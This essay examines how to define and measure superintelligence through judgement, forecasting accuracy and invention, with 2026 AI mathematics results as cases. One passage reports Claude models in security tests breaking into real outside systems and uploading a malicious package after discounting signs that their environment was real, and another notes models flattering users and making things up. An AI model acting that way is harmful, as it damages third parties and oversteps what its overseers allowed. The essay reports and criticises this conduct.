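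Even if the thesis is true, it only establishes which combinations are possible. The machines that people build learn from human writing, and they may pick up human aims along with human knowledge. Chang replies in effect that this hasn't been enough so far, since language models have become far more capable but still flatter their users and make things up. That is decent evidence that greater capability doesn't remove such faults quickly, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a fault can shrink for years before it disappears.

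Chang proposes adding wisdom as a separate layer above the system's other reasoning. Before the system acts, this layer must specify how far ahead it is considering consequences, which people it is considering and which losses would be irreversible. This would probably have prevented the deletion of the tests. It doesn't settle how far ahead the system should look or how much each person should count, and Chang leaves the hard cases to people.

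A machine that meets most definitions of superintelligence should be extremely good at judging what is true and how to achieve its aims. Whether those aims are good depends on how its makers built it.

### Knowing when to distrust oneself

Part of wisdom may be easier to separate from final goals. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi et al., 2024) defines wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, which no calculation can settle. A problem may be intractable because nobody can put the values involved on a single scale or list the possible outcomes in advance. Some decisions, such as having a child, change what a person wants, so it is unclear whether their present or future wishes should decide.

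People deal with such problems partly through rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", and partly by telling themselves a story about what would cause what. But rules of thumb often conflict. Johnson and colleagues describe Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows more about a patient's history. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust people who know more" are both sensible rules, and Daphne's skill is in recognising which one fits the situation.

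This skill is an example of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. According to Johnson and colleagues, it involves noticing when information is missing and looking for it, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking whether the result makes sense. They thought AI systems were particularly bad at it, since the models of the time often generated made-up answers instead of responding "I don't know".

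Metacognition isn't tied to a particular aim. A fraudster, for example, also benefits from knowing what he doesn't know. Johnson and colleagues point out that people who reason in this way tend to care more about the common good, and suggest that wise machines might too. But people learn to reflect on their own thinking while growing up among others who also teach them to be considerate. A machine trained differently might learn one without the other.

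A series of accidents in 2026 shows why metacognition matters in a capable system. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulated, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. It concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

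Breaking into those systems took a good deal of skill. The models' mistake about where they were is easier to excuse than what they did in spite of the doubt, because a sensible agent doesn't need to be sure that it has left the simulation before it stops. Suppose finishing the task in a simulation is worth 1 point and breaking into a real company's system costs 100. A model that is 95% sure it is in a simulation should expect to lose about 4 points by attacking:

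0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05

With these stakes, attacking makes sense only if the model is more than 99% sure. So a model could have estimated the odds quite accurately and still judged badly. Binet would probably have called this an absurd error, and a high average score on security tasks wouldn't have revealed it.

### Scoring forecasts

Researchers can measure judgement about facts by asking people to predict events and waiting to see what happens. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that, given such disagreement, it was unclear what "expert" even meant. Tetlock then collected and scored forecasts. People who do exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments are now called superforecasters.

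The usual score for forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecaster's probability for each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 to three events, and only the first two happen.

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
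|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Happened (1) | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | Happened (1) | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | Didn't happen (0) | 0.04 |

The average is 0.14 ÷ 3, or about 0.047. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone thinks an event is 70% likely and says so, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Claiming to be certain would worsen the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

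A good Brier score requires more than calibration, which is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often the forecaster is right. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21 and doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A better forecaster gives high probabilities on days when it rains and low ones on other days.

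The Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. Nobody can expect to do better than 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin, and almost anyone can score close to 0 on whether the Sun will rise. A score therefore means little without other scores on the same questions to compare it with, or a good way of adjusting for difficulty.

### Machines and superforecasters

Early claims that AI had matched people at forecasting relied on backtests, in which a model predicts events whose outcomes are already known. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such work, gives reasons for distrusting several of them. In one, a language model scored 0.0934 on 177 questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). But the researchers had afterwards adjusted the model's probabilities, and not the crowd's, to correct for over- or underconfidence. Without the adjustment, the model scored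 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The model may also have found articles written after the events.

ForecastBench avoids this problem by asking only about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, generates dataset questions automatically from sources such as Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia, and takes market questions from websites where people bet on or forecast events. Market questions more often concern one-off events that call for judgement.

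Models improved steadily on this test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found that superforecasters led the models by 0.017 Brier points, about a year's progress for the models. The institute expected the models to catch up in November 2026, with a 95% range of January 2026 to November 2027.

They caught up a little sooner. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final answer. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On all questions together, the accuracy of this system and of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind was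 statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the latest models have answered none of the same questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but it accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

Some forecasters at Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raise further objections in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. They complain that many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data helps more than judgement does. They also point out that new systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by luck. The company has an interest in the result, but the point about luck holds regardless. If 20 systems each have an independent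 10% chance of a lucky win, the chance that at least one wins is 88%.

Another weakness of market questions is that forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market's current price, which is itself a good forecast. According to *The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying the price, and none demonstrably did better.

Trusting the market can be a sign of good judgement, like Daphne's trust in her junior colleague. But if an AI and a superforecaster both mostly repeat the market price, equal scores show little about how well either could have judged without it. And a system with judgement far above the human level should forecast better than a price that humans set, at least where the price is wrong in ways that someone could have foreseen.

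The forecasting website Metaculus compares professionals and AI systems more directly, because both answer the same questions over the same period. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. Scores are in Metaculus's own points, where 0 is a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
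|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was so small that two equally skilled teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time by chance. The four best individual forecasters were still human, but people held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Only the best bots did this well, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

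Together, these results put the best AI systems roughly level with the best human forecasters. Some doubters have changed their minds. In August, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents were now close to the best humans, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he had seen AI agents take five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup. None of this evidence shows judgement far above the human level.

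### From forecasts to decisions

Even if a council knows how likely a flood is, it has to decide what to do about it. That requires conditional forecasts, such as how likely a flood would be if the town built a levee. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

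Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Towns with levees may well flood more often than towns without them, because people build levees where rivers flood. Someone who learned only that a town had a levee would be right to raise their estimate of its flood risk, but a council would be wrong to conclude that levees cause floods. The council needs a causal forecast, which compares the same town with and without the levee.

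Causal forecasts are difficult to score because nobody can observe both versions of the town. The institute's researchers are trying to get round this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like. This lets them check a forecast that, for example, building a city wall would halve the chance of defeat. The real world is more complicated, but the game might at least show whether a system that is good at ordinary forecasts is also good at causal ones.

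Alexander writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have also underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open problems in mathematics, during the year. One such miss could be bad luck, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, but misses in the same direction every year are stronger evidence of poor judgement. By Yudkowsky's test, nobody should be able to predict which way a superintelligence's estimates will be wrong, but anyone who had followed these forecasts could have predicted that they would underestimate progress.

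### How quickly a mind reaches a good judgement

Accuracy doesn't measure how long a forecast takes. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A machine that matches their accuracy in minutes is better for many purposes, as Good expected in 1959.

Comparing the speed of two minds is harder when their accuracy differs. Suppose a machine and a team of people answer the same questions, and each keeps improving its forecasts for a week. These Brier scores are invented, and lower is better.

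| Time spent | Machine | Human team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.20 | No answer yet |
| 1 hour | Slightly under 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 week | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The machine is well ahead after an hour, when the people score worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% to everything. After a week the people are ahead. So the machine answers sooner, but whether it reaches a *good* judgement sooner depends on how good the judgement has to be.

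If we fill in the gaps by assuming that each side improves by the same amount every time its thinking time doubles, the human team overtakes the machine after about 2.3 days, when both score about 0.18. The time each side needs to reach a given standard is as follows.

| Score that counts as good enough | Machine | Human team |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | A minute or less | 5.5 hours |
| 0.19 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 43 hours |
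| 0.17 | Almost 2 years | 3.5 days |

With a standard of 0.19, the machine is about 25 times faster than the people, but with a standard of 0.17, the people are about 200 times faster than the machine. Changing the standard by 0.02 therefore reverses the result, even though neither side's performance has changed. If the machine's score stops improving at 0.18, it never reaches 0.17, so its speed at that standard cannot be measured.

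A claim that one mind judges faster than another has to specify either a standard of quality that both answers must meet or a deadline by which both must answer. Which one to use depends on the decision. A paramedic has to choose a treatment within seconds, so a rough answer now is better than an excellent one next week. A government choosing where to bury nuclear waste for thousands of years can wait a week for the better answer.

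A mind is clearly faster at good judgement only if it reaches the required standard first, whatever that standard is. A machine that scored 0.14 after a minute would qualify, since the human team doesn't do that well in a week. It would also be a much better candidate for superintelligence than the machine in the table.

### Late answers, luck and no answers

Measuring such a curve takes far longer than making the judgements. A forecast of the sea level in 2100 may take a machine one minute, but nobody can score it until 2100. ForecastBench can publish a first ranking of a new system about ten days after the system enters, because many of the questions resolve quickly. But good judgement about next week may not carry over to the next fifty years, because the causes at work can change in that time.

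Luck makes good judgement harder to measure. If someone says that an event is 70% likely and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been excellent. Only a long record can separate skill from chance. Suppose one forecaster is truly better than another by an average of 0.01 Brier points, and the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. With 100 questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.015, which is larger than the lead. The lead reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold, only after about 900 questions. Few governments, let alone individuals, make 900 comparable decisions that anyone could score.

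Research taste, or judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, suffers from both difficulties. A fair test might give a machine and a group of scientists the same 50 proposals, ask each to choose the best five, and then carry out all 50. Carrying out only the chosen ones would be cheaper but would miss any brilliant proposal that everyone rejected. Even after the experiments, it can take decades to see which result mattered. People may also disagree about what matters, which is a question of aims.

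Judgement about aims can't be checked against a later outcome. To test wisdom, Johnson and colleagues suggest giving AI systems detailed social dilemmas of the kind that psychologists already give to people. Because the outcome of a dilemma doesn't show whether someone handled it wisely, human raters, or other models whose ratings agree with theirs, would score the reasoning on criteria fixed in advance.

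This could work for spotting foolishness, as Binet's questions did. But a system could learn to mention several points of view and admit uncertainty because raters like it, without this affecting what it does. Chang warns that a long chain of plausible statements isn't the same as understanding. Johnson and colleagues accept that no test can replace watching how a system behaves in the world.

They also ask how people would know if a machine's wisdom exceeded theirs. Suppose a machine recommends that the town close its school and spend everything on the levee, and every rater thinks this is foolish. The raters may be right, or the machine may have understood something about the townspeople's values that they missed. If the disagreement were about a fact, the raters could wait and see what the river does. But when it is about aims, they can only ask the machine for its reasons and see whether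 those reasons change their minds, which a persuasive machine might manage even if it was wrong.

Good described two ways of teaching a machine, which suggest why wisdom may be especially hard to raise above the human level. A machine that learns from its teachers' opinions can become about as good as they are, and faster. To become much better, it has to learn from its own successes and failures. It can do this when predicting floods or stock prices, because it can check its predictions against what happens. It can't check a judgement of how much a school is worth in this way, so it has to learn from people, who disagree with one another.

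## Inventive thought

People can check many inventions by building them, unlike judgements about aims. A machine could therefore learn to invent from its own successes and failures, the kind of learning that I. J. Good thought would let it outgrow its teachers. His argument about the "last invention" also depends on a machine being able to invent, because designing better machines is a kind of inventing.

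In 1965, Good wrote that the computers of his time had the advantage over people in "speed and accuracy for routine calculation", but that people had the advantage in imagination. In 1962, he had described a disappointing future in which machines would write music and poetry "at great speed", but most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He expected this only if machine intelligence had a ceiling, and he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

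Some recent predictions include the same division of work. The mathematician Terence Tao envisaged large collaborations with "humans claiming the creative parts" and AI doing most of the technical work, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article from June quoted in Willison (2026).

An intelligence explosion may need less imagination than the phrase "last invention" suggests. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Most of this gain comes from many small changes rather than rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At that rate, algorithms would become about 59,000 times more efficient in ten years. A machine that made only small improvements, but made them very quickly, could sustain this rate.

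### New, useful and not obvious

An inventive idea has to be new, useful and not obvious. A string of a million random digits is almost certainly new, and nobody could have guessed it, but it is useless. A spare door key is useful but not new. A mug with this year's date on it is new and useful, but any potter could have thought of it.

Patent law has had to define similar conditions precisely enough for courts to apply. US law refuses a patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious, before the filing date, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Courts assume that this imaginary person knows all the relevant earlier work, which no real engineer does, but has only an ordinary engineer's creativity.

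Courts also accept indirect evidence of whether an invention was obvious. It probably wasn't if an industry had wanted a solution for decades and other inventors had tried and failed. It may have been obvious if several inventors reached it independently at about the same time.

A complete definition also has to specify tools and time, since a chemist who could test every possible molecule would eventually find almost any drug. So an idea is inventive if it serves some purpose, was unknown at a given date, and would not have occurred to skilled people using the tools of that date within a stated amount of working time.

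The law professor Ryan Abbott argues in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that AI will undermine the patent standard, which excludes inventions that would be obvious to a skilled person in the field. He argues that once researchers routinely use inventive machines, the standard should be a skilled person who has one, and eventually the machine itself. As the machines improve, he expects that more and more inventions will be obvious to them, until nothing qualifies for a patent.

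This argument is sensible for patents, which exist to encourage inventions that people would otherwise not make or disclose. If any company could get the same drug by asking its own machine, there would be little reason to grant one company a monopoly. But if the same test defined inventiveness, a world full of such machines would produce more new drugs and engines than ever, and none of them would count as inventive. A definition of superintelligence based on invention therefore has to hold the skilled person to a fixed date and set of tools, as Genewein and colleagues do when they give their experts the technology of 2010.

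### Lovelace's objection

Some people have denied that a machine could originate anything. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection that machines can't originate anything in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He asked who could be certain that their own original work hadn't grown from a seed planted by their teachers. He also said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had done his calculations carelessly. Surprise alone doesn't prove much, since a roulette wheel surprises people too. He made a better point when he said people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a set of facts immediately knows everything that follows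 from them. Mathematicians, for example, have had the usual axioms of their subject for about a century and still don't know all the theorems that follow.

By 1962 Lovelace's objection had become a cliché at computing conferences, where people said that a computer does only what its programmers tell it, except when it goes wrong. Good replied that some computer proofs were better than anything the programmers would have thought of. One example was a proof that if the sides OA and OB of a triangle AOB are equal, so are the angles at A and B. A common textbook proof draws an extra line down the middle of the triangle. The computer's proof avoids this by comparing AOB with BOA, the same triangle flipped over. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at A and B are equal.

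The programmers may not have thought of this proof, but Pappus of Alexandria had, in about the fourth century.

### Boden's kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the mind that has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. The computer's triangle proof could only be psychologically creative, because someone had already found it. A psychologist may find both kinds equally interesting, because a child who rediscovers a theorem may have to think just as hard as the first person who proved it. But a definition of superintelligence has to require historically creative ideas, because a machine that only rediscovered things would be no help with a disease that nobody can cure.

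Boden also described three ways of reaching a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, as Descartes did when he used algebra to describe curves. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted set of rules, such as another theorem that follows from Euclid's axioms. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as mathematicians did in the nineteenth century when they dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and found geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees.

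Whether an idea explores a set of rules or transforms it depends on how someone describes the rules. Dropping the parallel axiom transforms Euclid's geometry, but it is exploration for someone whose rules already allow any consistent set of axioms. A sceptic can therefore nearly always describe a machine's idea as exploration, and an enthusiast can usually find a rule it broke.

### AI mathematics in 2026

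Mathematics is convenient for testing these definitions because computers can check proofs and mathematicians keep good records of open problems. AI systems produced results on all of the following problems in 2026.

| Problem | Who posed it | When | AI result released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann | 1859 | 20 November |
| Unit distance problem | Paul Erdős | 1946 | 20 May |
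| VP ≠ VNP | Leslie Valiant | Late 1970s | 23 November |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Subhash Khot | 2002 | 6 October |
| Unitary synthesis problem | Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg | 2007 | 6 October |

People posed all five problems and then failed to solve them for 19 to 167 years. By the courts' indirect test, the solutions weren't obvious.

The two results dated 6 October come from a batch of 722 manuscripts by an OpenAI model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, puts the number of breakthrough results at 372. One of them is a method for multiplying whole numbers in fewer steps than a limit that had stood since the 1960s. Going by the formula, it would save less than one part in a trillion on numbers a trillion digits long. Nobody will use it for actual multiplication, but mathematicians care that the limit can be broken at all, so "useful" has to include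 results that are useful for understanding.

The batch also varied in how surprising the answers were. Hardly anyone had doubted that L = BPL, meaning that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, so only the proof could be a surprise. The unitary synthesis problem asks whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation quickly with help from a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. The answer is yes, though Aaronson writes that most experts expected no.

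Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains what computer checking can establish. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts because of a sign error. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the main theorem. The manuscript on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, has code for one of its corollaries instead.

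A person also has to check that the statement in the code means what it should. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the idea is new.

#### Borrowed ideas and a new code

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the AI system's counterexample to Erdős's conjecture innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Connecting ideas in this way is combinational creativity, and a machine trained on a wide range of texts has an advantage at it, since few people know two distant fields well enough to notice that one can help the other. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, so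 they could understand and use the idea once they had it.

The model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is better evidence of something new. Roughly, the conjecture is that, for puzzles with many constraints, no fast method can reliably distinguish those where nearly all the constraints can hold together from those where hardly any can. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She told him that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Such a code stores information with built-in redundancy, so that a test can catch errors by looking at only a few symbols. The new code has a strange recursive construction and differs from the "long code" and "short code" that researchers already had.

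Moshkovitz is about as skilled as anyone the definition could refer to, and the idea was not obvious to her even after she saw it. She found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. She also suspects there is another proof, based on a more natural code.

On the other side, there is some evidence that leading experts already thought a new code might be the way forward. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had recently proved a weaker relative of the conjecture, also using a new code construction. Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's result on 11 September, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). His team posted its 95-page paper three days later. The particular code that proved the full conjecture still seems to have been far from obvious.

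#### Two proofs on one day

The VP ≠ VNP problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. On large grids, the minus signs allow shortcuts that make the determinant easy to calculate. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

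Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the methods look similar. Both compress a calculation in a highly non-trivial way and then finish with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalisation constructs something that differs from every item on a list and so can't be on it. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that mathematicians developed to attack this kind of problem.

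Patent law's indirect evidence on obviousness conflicts here. Experts had failed for more than 45 years, so the method can't have been obvious to them. But two companies' systems reached similar methods at nearly the same time, which suggests that the method was fairly obvious to the best AI of November 2026, unless one company had heard about the other's approach. If the skilled person is allowed to use such a system, Abbott's prediction has already come true for this problem.

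#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how closely the number of primes follows a simple estimate. Up to a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that AI had already proved a weaker version with most of the same consequences for number theory.

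Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's letter describing the proof. Alpöge had them try to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he found the right place to try this. Claude then went ahead of him. The proof descends from an older argument by Stepanov, which solves a similar problem using a property called multiplicity. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, so Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of "theta lifts", a known construction in number theory. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand links.

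Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, objects that the proof required extensive human guidance and that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts. He is right about the guidance, which makes this proof a less clear case of machine invention than the new code. But Alpöge's letter describes some of the ideas from the simpler setting as new, and Marcus was writing two days after the announcement, when hardly anyone could have found new concepts in 17.4 million lines of code.

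Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37", a move AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in ten thousand. That estimate is a rare measure of how obvious an idea is to skilled people. It was possible because Go has a fixed list of legal moves and a large record of human games, and nobody has anything similar for proofs.

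#### Whether new concepts came out

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should contain ideas that people can grasp and share. Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Alpöge himself encouraged people to think of the proof as unreadable by saying it was over 250,000 pages long. He later called this a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

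This is a reasonable complaint about what mathematicians want from a proof, but it doesn't show that nothing was invented. If a mathematician died and left a correct proof in terrible handwriting, people would credit her with inventing it even if they needed years to understand it.

According to McBurnett, a team at Anthropic working with Claude cut the proof within days to about 300,000 lines, one fifty-eighth of its original length. Another mathematician used AI to produce a readable 73-page account, which still assumes some steps without proof. Within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of related problems, though its result still depends on three published theorems. The method must contain some reusable ideas, since other people were able to shorten the proof and extend the method. But Alpöge thinks that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and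 that any real difficulty means the current "setup is just dumb".

McBurnett quotes an old saying that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones make conjectures and the greatest write definitions. By this standard, the AI systems of 2026 have mostly done the work of good mathematicians, although the new code in the Unique Games proof comes close to a new definition. They have not yet posed a question that mathematicians consider as important as Riemann's. That would be difficult to do in a year, since his question is important partly because of what people learned from 167 years of working on it.

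The division of labour that Tao described in June has nevertheless started to reverse. In November, three computer scientists published the first linear-time method that doesn't use randomness for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Aaronson quotes their statement that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas. The three scientists checked the ideas and made them easier to read.

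### Tests of creativity

Psychologists usually measure creativity with tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. In one well-known test, people list as many uses as possible for an everyday object such as a brick. Scorers count the ideas and judge how varied and how rare they are. If 60 out of 100 people suggest a doorstop and one suggests grinding the brick into pigment, the pigment answer scores higher for originality.

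Koivisto and Grassini gave a test of this kind to 256 people and three chatbots in 2023. The chatbots scored higher on average, but the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. Those chatbots are long out of date, and newer ones may well do better.

A higher score would still be hard to interpret. People have published answers to these tests for decades, so a language model may simply remember that a brick can be ground into pigment. Scorers would call that answer original because few other test-takers gave it, even though people had thought of it before and the model had already seen it. Answers also barely have to be useful, since test-takers don't have to carry them out.

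Asking experts to rate research ideas comes closer to measuring invention. Si, Yang and Hashimoto did this in 2024 with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Some of the researchers wrote ideas, and an AI system produced others on the same topics. Reviewers scored the ideas without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas averaged 4.84.

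The AI system's ideas were less varied than this suggests. It generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct. A laboratory that kept asking for more would mostly get repeats, even though each idea might look new to a reviewer who sees it once.

The reviewers also disagreed a good deal. The researchers used half of the reviewers' scores to predict which ideas the other half would place near the top or the bottom. These predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

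In a 2025 follow-up study, the same researchers had 43 experts carry out ideas from the first study. Each expert received an idea at random, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, and the AI's earlier lead disappeared. Writing a proposal that sounds new is easy when the writer doesn't have to make it work, and reviewers can't easily tell which proposals will fail.

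The AI in these studies dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. But it is a good reason to distrust any claim about machine creativity that rests on ratings of untested ideas.

### The Einstein test

An idea that looks new may already be in a model's training data. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The mathematician who runs the website listing the problems explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers, which was useful work but not invention.

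Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would rule this out. Developers would train a model only on what people knew up to about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The theory couldn't be in the training data, because nobody had thought of it yet. Examiners also know the discovery was possible, because a person made it.

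Some of the important ideas were available by 1911. Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and in 1911 he predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight by about 0.83 seconds of arc. The finished theory of general relativity gives about twice that. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was shifting by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain. A model would still have to connect these ideas and find the right equations, which is very difficult and took Einstein four more years. A cutoff of 1904, before special relativity, would be a much harder test.

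A good way to mark the answer is to check whether its equations give the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit without any adjustment. That result would have impressed physicists in 1911, so the examiners wouldn't need to rely on knowing which theory won.

Keeping later knowledge out of the test is harder. An old book may have a modern introduction, and a scanned newspaper may have the wrong date. The questions can also give the answer away. Asking the model whether gravity might be the curvature of space and time would give it the central idea. Even asking it to reconcile gravity with special relativity would reveal which problem was worth years of work, and choosing that problem was part of Einstein's achievement.

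A failure would also be hard to interpret, because much less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use. In December 2025, a group including researchers at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs as early as 1913, built to study how people thought in the past. The models learned from about 80 billion tokens, or pieces of words, while large modern models learn from hundreds of times as many. A small model like this might fail to find general relativity only because it had learned from too little text to be good at physics. Adding text written after 1911 would make the model more capable but spoil the test.

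### Ideas ahead of their time

Some good ideas look useless or wrong when they first appear. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. Even a panel of the most skilled people available in 1870 would probably have given his paper a low score.

The limits of expert ratings matter more for a superintelligence than for a merely clever machine. The further an idea is from what experts already think, the less likely it is to be obvious to them, but the harder it may be for them to recognise its value. Ratings could therefore favour a machine slightly more inventive than people over one that was far more inventive.

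Mathematics partly avoids this problem. Moshkovitz compared the Unique Games paper to the work of someone on psychedelics, and a human author who submitted it to a journal without Lean code might have waited years for anyone to take it seriously. The code let people accept the result before they understood it. Few other fields have a comparable way to check results, and even in mathematics, a Lean proof doesn't show which of 372 results will matter in fifty years.

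The alternative is to carry out ideas that experts reject. If one rejected idea in a thousand is brilliant, someone would have to try about 700 to have a better-than-even chance of finding a brilliant one. At 100 hours each, the time the experts in Si and colleagues' study spent, this would take about 35 years of full-time work. A machine that can run its own experiments could do it much faster when the experiments are computer programs, but it would still have to wait for plants to grow in an experiment like Mendel's with peas.

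## Fast good judgement and inventive thought as a joint definition

A superintelligence could be defined as a mind that reaches good judgements much faster than the best humans and has a much greater capacity for inventive thought. Bostrom's 1998 definition already includes general wisdom and scientific creativity. The joint definition adds speed and leaves out his other example, social skills.

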